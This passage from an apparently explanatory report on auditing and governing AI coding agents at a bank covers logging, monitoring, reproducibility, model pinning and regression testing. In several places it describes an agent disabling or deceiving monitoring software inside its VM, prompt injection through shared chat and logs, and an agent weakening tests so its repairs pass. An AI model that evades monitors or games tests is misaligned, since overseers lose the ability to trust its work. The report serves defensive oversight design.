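With Claude Code's default settings, an auditor could learn that the payments agent ran a command at 10:42 but not which command. Anthropic also warns that when a bank reaches the model through a cloud provider, Claude Code's events normally identify the user only by an installation number and a session number, so the bank has to add the developer's name itself.

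Claude Code can also report when a developer changes its permission mode, and it can export a hash of each machine's central settings. If 200 laptops should have the same policy and three report a different hash, security staff know which three to examine. These records are useful evidence that the controls are operating effectively.

Customers of Anthropic's Enterprise plan can also retrieve full session transcripts from Anthropic's servers through a beta service. The service excludes sessions that use the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. A bank that buys Claude through one of these platforms therefore needs to rely on its own logs.

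### When isolation hides the agent

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on staff computers to watch for suspicious programs and files. When corporate security teams evaluated Cowork, they asked why their EDR could not monitor what happened inside it. Anthropic explained that the virtual machine (VM) that contained the agent also kept the EDR out. The EDR could detect that a VM was running but could not inspect the programs inside it.

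In May 2026 Anthropic described letting administrators retrieve event logs afterwards as a mitigation, and acknowledged that this was not the same as live monitoring. If an agent sent out a credential at 10:42 and the security team collected the log at noon, the team could investigate the theft but would be too late to stop it.

Anthropic now describes Cowork's export as a real-time stream, which removes much of the delay. The events come from Cowork itself and cover its tool calls rather than every program inside the VM, so the stream does not fully replace EDR. For sessions on a user's computer, the exporter also runs on that computer by default, so a fault there could affect both the agent and its log.

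The payments team would have the same problem if it moved its agent into a VM. The bank could install monitoring software inside the VM, but Ghosh argues that an agent with full control of the VM could stop that software or feed it false information. Records made at the VM's boundary are harder to interfere with, but they don't show what happens inside. Using both would let the security staff look for differences between them.

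### Secrets, storage and retention

The most useful logs are also the most sensitive, because a prompt may contain part of a customer's email and a command may contain a password. Anthropic warns that detailed logging can capture such values and advises customers to filter them. If the payments team sent everything to a monitoring system that hundreds of staff can search, the log could become an easier target than the repository.

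The bank could keep the prompts and command output in a restricted store and put only their hashes in the main audit record. It could then delete a customer's personal data from the store without breaking the hash chain. However, an attacker can recover a short password from a plain hash by hashing likely passwords until one matches. The bank can prevent this with a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key.

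Malicious text in a log can also mislead another agent. After Anthropic's phishing exercise in February 2026, staff shared the working prompt in an internal chat channel, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. The team added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. A bank that uses an agent to analyse its logs should treat the contents of those logs as untrusted.

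Full logs also grow quickly, because each request to the model can repeat the whole conversation so far. If each of 100 turns adds 10 kilobytes, storing every request in full takes about 50 megabytes, while storing only the new text from each turn takes about 1 megabyte. Suppliers also shorten long entries. GitHub limits each streamed record to 1 megabyte and marks any that it has cut, so an auditor can tell that something is missing.

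The supplier's copy of the records may not last long enough for an investigation. GitHub's interface for retrieving Copilot sessions on demand covers only the last 48 hours, while its audit log shows agents' actions for 180 days. OpenAI keeps compliance logs for 30 days and tells customers to download them continuously if they need them for longer. In the refund case, where customers complain after three months, OpenAI's copy would be gone. Anthropic's *Visibility* advises organisations to set up recording before staff receive access, because nobody can recreate the missing records later.

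A zero-retention contract makes the bank's own copy even more important. To protect its source code, the bank may want the supplier to delete every prompt immediately, but its rules may require it to keep records of changes to payment software for years. It can do both by storing the records itself. The bank should also check whether turning on a supplier's compliance service creates a copy on the supplier's servers.

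OpenAI's *Admin Setup* lists zero data retention for the terminal and editor versions of Codex under ChatGPT Enterprise, but its *Governance* describes audit records that include prompt text and last up to 30 days. Both could be accurate if they cover different systems, so the bank should ask OpenAI to confirm in writing what it would keep from a terminal session.

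## Reproducibility of code and of agent runs

An auditor who has the full record of the payments repair might try to check it by giving the agent the same ticket again. The agent could easily write a different repair, which would not mean that the record was false or that the original repair was unsafe. People use "reproducible" for three different requirements, and a bank that mixes them up may reject a tool for failing one the bank doesn't need.

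| Demand | What has to match | When a review needs it | Can the bank get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same answer from the same prompt | The text the model writes | To debug an agent or compare test results | Only roughly from a hosted model; exactly on its own hardware, usually at some cost in speed |
| The same program from the same source | Every bit of the finished release | To confirm that the live software came from the reviewed code | Yes, for most software, with some engineering work |
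| A reconstruction of a past run | What the agent read and did, and with what authority | To investigate an incident | Yes, if the bank kept the records |

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), a paper on applying repeatable builds to AI, suggests deciding which parts of a process must be deterministic to meet a given requirement, and what that would cost. The payments team needs to be able to repeat the steps that turn reviewed code into the live program, but not the process of writing the code.

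### Why the same prompt can get a different answer

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. The software around the model then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software always picks the most probable option. Some services also accept a seed, a number that makes the random choices repeat.

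The prompt may also have changed between runs. An agent's harness reassembles the context at every turn, so a new comment on the ticket, or even a test log that reports 0.43 seconds instead of 0.42, changes what the model receives. A different answer can then lead to a different command, whose output changes the context further.

Suppliers can also change the model behind a name. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI pointed the name "chat-latest" at a new version of its model, so a customer who kept using that name got a different model without editing anything.

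The remaining cause is arithmetic. Computers store most fractions and very large numbers with limited precision and round after each step. Double precision, a common format, keeps about 16 significant digits, so the order of additions can matter:

(10^20 − 10^20) + 1 = 1

10^20 + (−10^20 + 1) = 0

In the second line, the computer must first store −10^20 + 1, which needs 20 digits. That is more than the number format can hold, so the computer rounds the result to −10^20 and loses the 1. Models usually run in formats with even fewer digits, and each piece of text they produce depends on a very large number of additions.

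### How server load changes an answer at temperature zero

Rounding makes results vary only because the server does not always add the numbers in the same order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains why the order changes. The routines that produce a model's answers give identical results if they receive exactly the same group of requests. The unpredictable order in which a graphics processor's many cores finish is often given as the cause, but these routines normally avoid depending on it.

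To save time, a server processes requests from many customers together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the processor groups the numbers in a sum. Suppose the payments developer sends a prompt at 3 a.m., when the batch is small. The processor might split one long sum into four parts to keep all its cores busy, then add the four results. If the developer sends the same prompt at 10 a.m., when the batch is large enough for each core to handle a whole sum, the processor adds the same numbers in a different order, so the rounding differs.

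The difference is usually tiny, but it can change which word comes next when two candidates have almost equal probabilities. Everything the model writes afterwards builds on that word. The developer can't see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random.

Thinking Machines Lab tested whether a model repeats its answers at temperature zero by asking Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so variation between answers does not necessarily mean that some are worse.

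The researchers then replaced the routines with batch-invariant ones, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. All 1,000 answers became identical. They measured the slowdown on a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, which normally took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers. The first repeatable version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 62 per cent longer than normal.

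### Later work and what commercial services promise

Other engineers soon reduced that slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a repeatable mode for SGLang, an open-source program for running models, and reports an average slowdown of 34 per cent. In 50 trials of one test, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs and the repeatable mode always produced one. LMSYS recommended the repeatable mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility because it was still much slower.

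The slowdown can also affect people who don't need repeatable answers. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request for repeatable output cut the speed of its whole batch by 56 per cent. *CoRun* (2026) instead controls the size and shape of the work the processor receives, and handled 15 to 324 per cent more work than batch-invariant methods in the same time.

By November 2026, making output repeatable slowed some systems only slightly. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps the fast routines but fixes the values that decide which routine the server uses. It took 4 to 17 per cent longer per piece of text than the standard settings, while existing repeatable modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. In the same paper, changing only the load on a standard SGLang server changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5 per cent.

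Repeatable arithmetic also depends on the rest of the server. Servers often save their work on the opening part of a prompt and reuse it. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines how this reuse can change an answer even when the server handles a request alone. *Vosti* (2026) argues more broadly that repeatable routines are not enough if the scheduler or the saved work gives them different inputs. A bank running its own model would therefore have to keep the whole set-up constant, including the server software and its settings.

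Hosted services offer weaker guarantees of reproducibility. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* says that customers can get "(mostly) deterministic" outputs by reusing the same seed and settings. OpenAI also provides a "system fingerprint", a value that changes when it alters its configuration. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, warns that answers can vary even when the seed and fingerprint match. Customers may also be losing the seed option. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reports that OpenAI has deprecated it in one interface and doesn't offer it in another.

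Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature among the settings removed from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, so a bank using that version can't set the temperature to zero. Requiring the payments agent to always give the same answer would therefore rule out most hosted models. It would also add little safety, because a model can make the same bad repair every time.

### From a reviewed commit to a repeatable release

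Two human developers would probably write different repairs too, and banks have never required the repairs to match. The colleague who reviews the agent's work approves a specific commit. Once the code-hosting service merges it, the bank can base every later step on that fixed text.

The payments software also contains packages that other people wrote. A lock file lists the exact version of each package and usually its hash, so the build service can refuse a download that doesn't match. The reviewer still has to check changes to the lock file, because one edited line can bring in thousands of lines of new code. The build service compiles the merged commit with the same compiler and system libraries each time, and signs the release.

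No step after the review should use a model to write or change anything in the release. If the build calls an agent to generate a settings file, the reviewed commit no longer determines what customers use. The agent should generate the file before the review and include it in the change request.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation, describes how a build service can produce provenance, which is verifiable information about the source, tools and steps behind a piece of software. For the payments release, the provenance would identify the release by its hash and name the repository, commit, build service and build instructions.

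SLSA's three build levels differ in how hard it is to forge this information. At level 1 the provenance exists, but someone could have changed it. At level 2 a hosted build service generates and signs it. Level 3 also requires the service to stop builds from influencing one another and to keep the signing key away from the steps a project defines. The payments team has a particular reason to want level 3, because its agent edits tests and the build service runs them. At a lower level, code written by the agent might reach the key and sign false provenance.

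Provenance prevents a bad release only if something checks it. The bank's deployment system should refuse any release whose signature is invalid or whose provenance names an unexpected repository, branch or build service.

Provenance does not show that the source code is safe. In the Amazon Q incident, the attacker's code was already in the official repository when AWS built the release, so accurate provenance would have linked the malicious version to the correct repository. Code review and restricted write access are needed to prevent that kind of attack.

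### What a reproducible build adds

Even with a signed statement, the bank must trust the build service. A reproducible build reduces the need for that trust because anyone with the same source and build environment can produce a bit-for-bit identical release. The bank's internal auditors could rebuild the payments software on a separate machine and compare its hash with the live version's. If an intruder had tampered with the main build service, the hashes would differ.

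Reproducible builds would have helped against an attack like the one on SolarWinds, which came to light in December 2020. Intruders changed the company's network-management software during the build, so reviewers who read the stored source code would not have found the malicious part. An independent rebuild from that source would have produced a different program from the one SolarWinds released.

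Many builds fail the comparison for harmless reasons. A compiler may put the current time or the name of a folder into the program, or a packaging tool may add files in a different order. Engineers have to remove these differences one by one, and until they do, a mismatch is hard to interpret. SLSA does not require reproducible builds, so a bank might start with signed provenance for all its software and make only the payments release reproducible.

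### When an agent changes a live system

None of this helps if the agent acts directly on a live system, because the action takes effect without a reviewed commit or a build. Suppose faulty software has paid 300 refunds twice, and the bank asks an agent to reverse the extra payments in the live database. The agent finds the right 300 when it rehearses on a copy, but in the live run it words its query slightly differently and reverses 312 payments.

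If an agent has changed a database, running its task again would not show what went wrong, because the second run would start from different data. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents may combine tools in unexpected sequences and turn minor errors into major operational problems. A successful test run can't rule out such a sequence in a later run.

The bank can avoid much of this by having the agent write a script instead of making the change itself. The script would list the 300 payments and stop if it found more or fewer. A colleague would review the script, and an ordinary program without a model would run it exactly as reviewed. The agent could word its search differently in each draft, but only the approved version would affect customers' money.

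An engineer may not have time for this during an outage. The bank could still give an agent read-only access to diagnose the fault, or let it perform one narrow operation, such as restarting a named service. A person should make any broader change.

### Reconstructing a run after the model has gone

Auditors can reconstruct a run without rerunning the model. They start from the original commit and environment, then apply the saved edits and run the saved commands in order. If the hashes of the resulting files match the recorded hashes, the record accounts for the change. For steps that depended on a ticket or database, auditors use the saved contents, because the originals may have changed.

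Suppliers retire old models, which can make an agent's run impossible to repeat. According to Anthropic, the company announced the retirement of Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 June 2026, and requests to the model failed from 5 August. If the payments agent had used Opus 4.1 for its repair on 14 May, the auditor investigating customers' complaints three months later could not have rerun the repair. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and hopes to make past models available again, but has given no date.

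A newer model is a poor substitute for the original because it might not make the same mistake. It may also be unable to use part of the old conversation. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that only certain other models can use reasoning produced by Opus 5.5, and that the service drops any reasoning the new model can't read. The request still succeeds, so the auditor might not notice the loss.

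### Pinned models and retirement dates

Pinning a model means choosing one exact version instead of a name that can later refer to a different version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that each model ID refers to fixed weights and configuration, and that updated versions get new IDs. Some short names for models before the 4.6 generation can change which version they refer to. From Claude 4.6 onwards, a name without a date is a fixed version, though it may look like one of these short names.

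A pinned model's behaviour can still change. Anthropic says it may change the infrastructure around the model, including the safety filters and sampling software, and that this occasionally causes minor differences. Customers can also set Opus 5.5 to retry declined requests on another model, and one option lets Anthropic choose which. If the payments team used that option, a model the bank had never reviewed could write part of the repair. The bank should either switch that option off or approve every model Anthropic could choose.

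Pinning also lasts only until the supplier retires the version:

| Model | Notice of retirement | Retirement date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None yet | No earlier than 22 September 2027 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | None yet | No earlier than 9 November 2027 |

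Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models, while OpenAI gave six months for GPT-5.3 Codex. A bank that needs three months to approve a model should start testing a replacement before Anthropic's notice arrives, because 60 days would be too short. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they sell. Banks that buy through a cloud platform should check the platform's retirement dates themselves, since Anthropic advises them not to rely on its emails.

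In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer asks whether to replace an expiring dated version of GPT-5 mini with the undated name. A bank that did this might keep its software running, but it would no longer know in advance which version it was using. It is safer to test the next dated version before switching to it.

### Tests after a model, prompt or tool changes

A regression test checks whether something that used to work still does. To test the payments agent this way, the bank could keep a set of past repairs with known good results and add some traps, such as a ticket that contains a planted instruction or a failing test that would be easy to weaken instead of fixing the code. The agent should not have access to the set, because it could read the answers.

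Changing the model can affect how a workflow behaves as well as the quality of the code. Anthropic lists several differences between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, some of which cause obvious failures. For example, Opus 5.5 rejects requests that force the model to use a particular tool, so a workflow that forced it to call a security scanner would stop with an error.

Two changed defaults are easier to miss. Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort, while Opus 5 defaulted to high. The short notes that the model writes between tool calls also now arrive without their text by default. The bank's log could lose those notes on the day of the upgrade without any error, so its tests should check the records as well as the repairs.

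The amount of retesting can depend on what changed:

| Change | What may be different | What to repeat before use |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Code quality, resistance to planted instructions, default settings | The full test set and the risk owner's decision |
| Edited prompt or instruction file | Which commands the agent tries | The affected tasks and the traps |
| New tool or connector | What the agent can reach and what untrusted text it reads | The access review, and traps placed in the new tool's output |
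| Harness update | Permission checks, sandbox defaults and logging | Tests of those limits and of the log |
| Same model on another platform | Server software, logging and retirement dates | A sample of past repairs and the logging tests |

*Same Request, Different Answer* supports the caution in the last row, citing a study in which switching only the software that ran a model changed its test scores by up to 16.6 points.

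Because answers vary between runs, the bank has to run each task several times and compare rates. If the old model repaired 90 of 100 tests and the new one repaired 84, chance could explain the difference, but it almost certainly could not explain a difference between 900 and 840 out of 1,000. Fixed limits need a stricter standard, so if the sandbox lets the agent read the deployment key even once, the bank should stop the upgrade and find out why.

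A contract that requires notice of model changes gives the bank time for these tests, but it may not cover small infrastructure changes. The bank could detect those by running a few of its test repairs every night and investigating when the results fall outside their usual range.

### APRA's criticism of point-in-time assurance

These nightly tests help reduce reliance on one-off and sample-based checks. APRA criticised that reliance because AI models "learn, adapt and degrade over time". The criticism still applies to a pinned coding model, even though its weights stay the same, because the harness, packages, tickets and server software around it keep changing.

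Sampling works well for checking the merge rule, but it can easily miss rare failures by an agent. Suppose the payments agent weakened a test in 8 of its 1,000 sessions in a year. An auditor who examined 25 sessions at random would have about an 82 per cent chance of finding none of the eight. The auditor could then correctly report that the sample was clean while eight bad repairs were in use.

Software can instead check all 1,000 sessions for warning signs, such as deleted tests or attempts to reach a blocked address. It won't recognise every bad repair, so people still need to read some sessions in full. They can choose the most suspicious ones as well as a random sample. APRA expects firms to monitor AI continuously, in proportion to how critical its use is. An agent that edits payment code would need closer attention than one that corrects internal documentation.

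Monitoring also has to lead to a decision. The bank could agree in advance that if blocked connections rose from 2 to 9 per 100 sessions after an update, security staff would suspend the agent and return to the previous version. They should check beforehand that the previous version is still available, since the supplier may have retired it.
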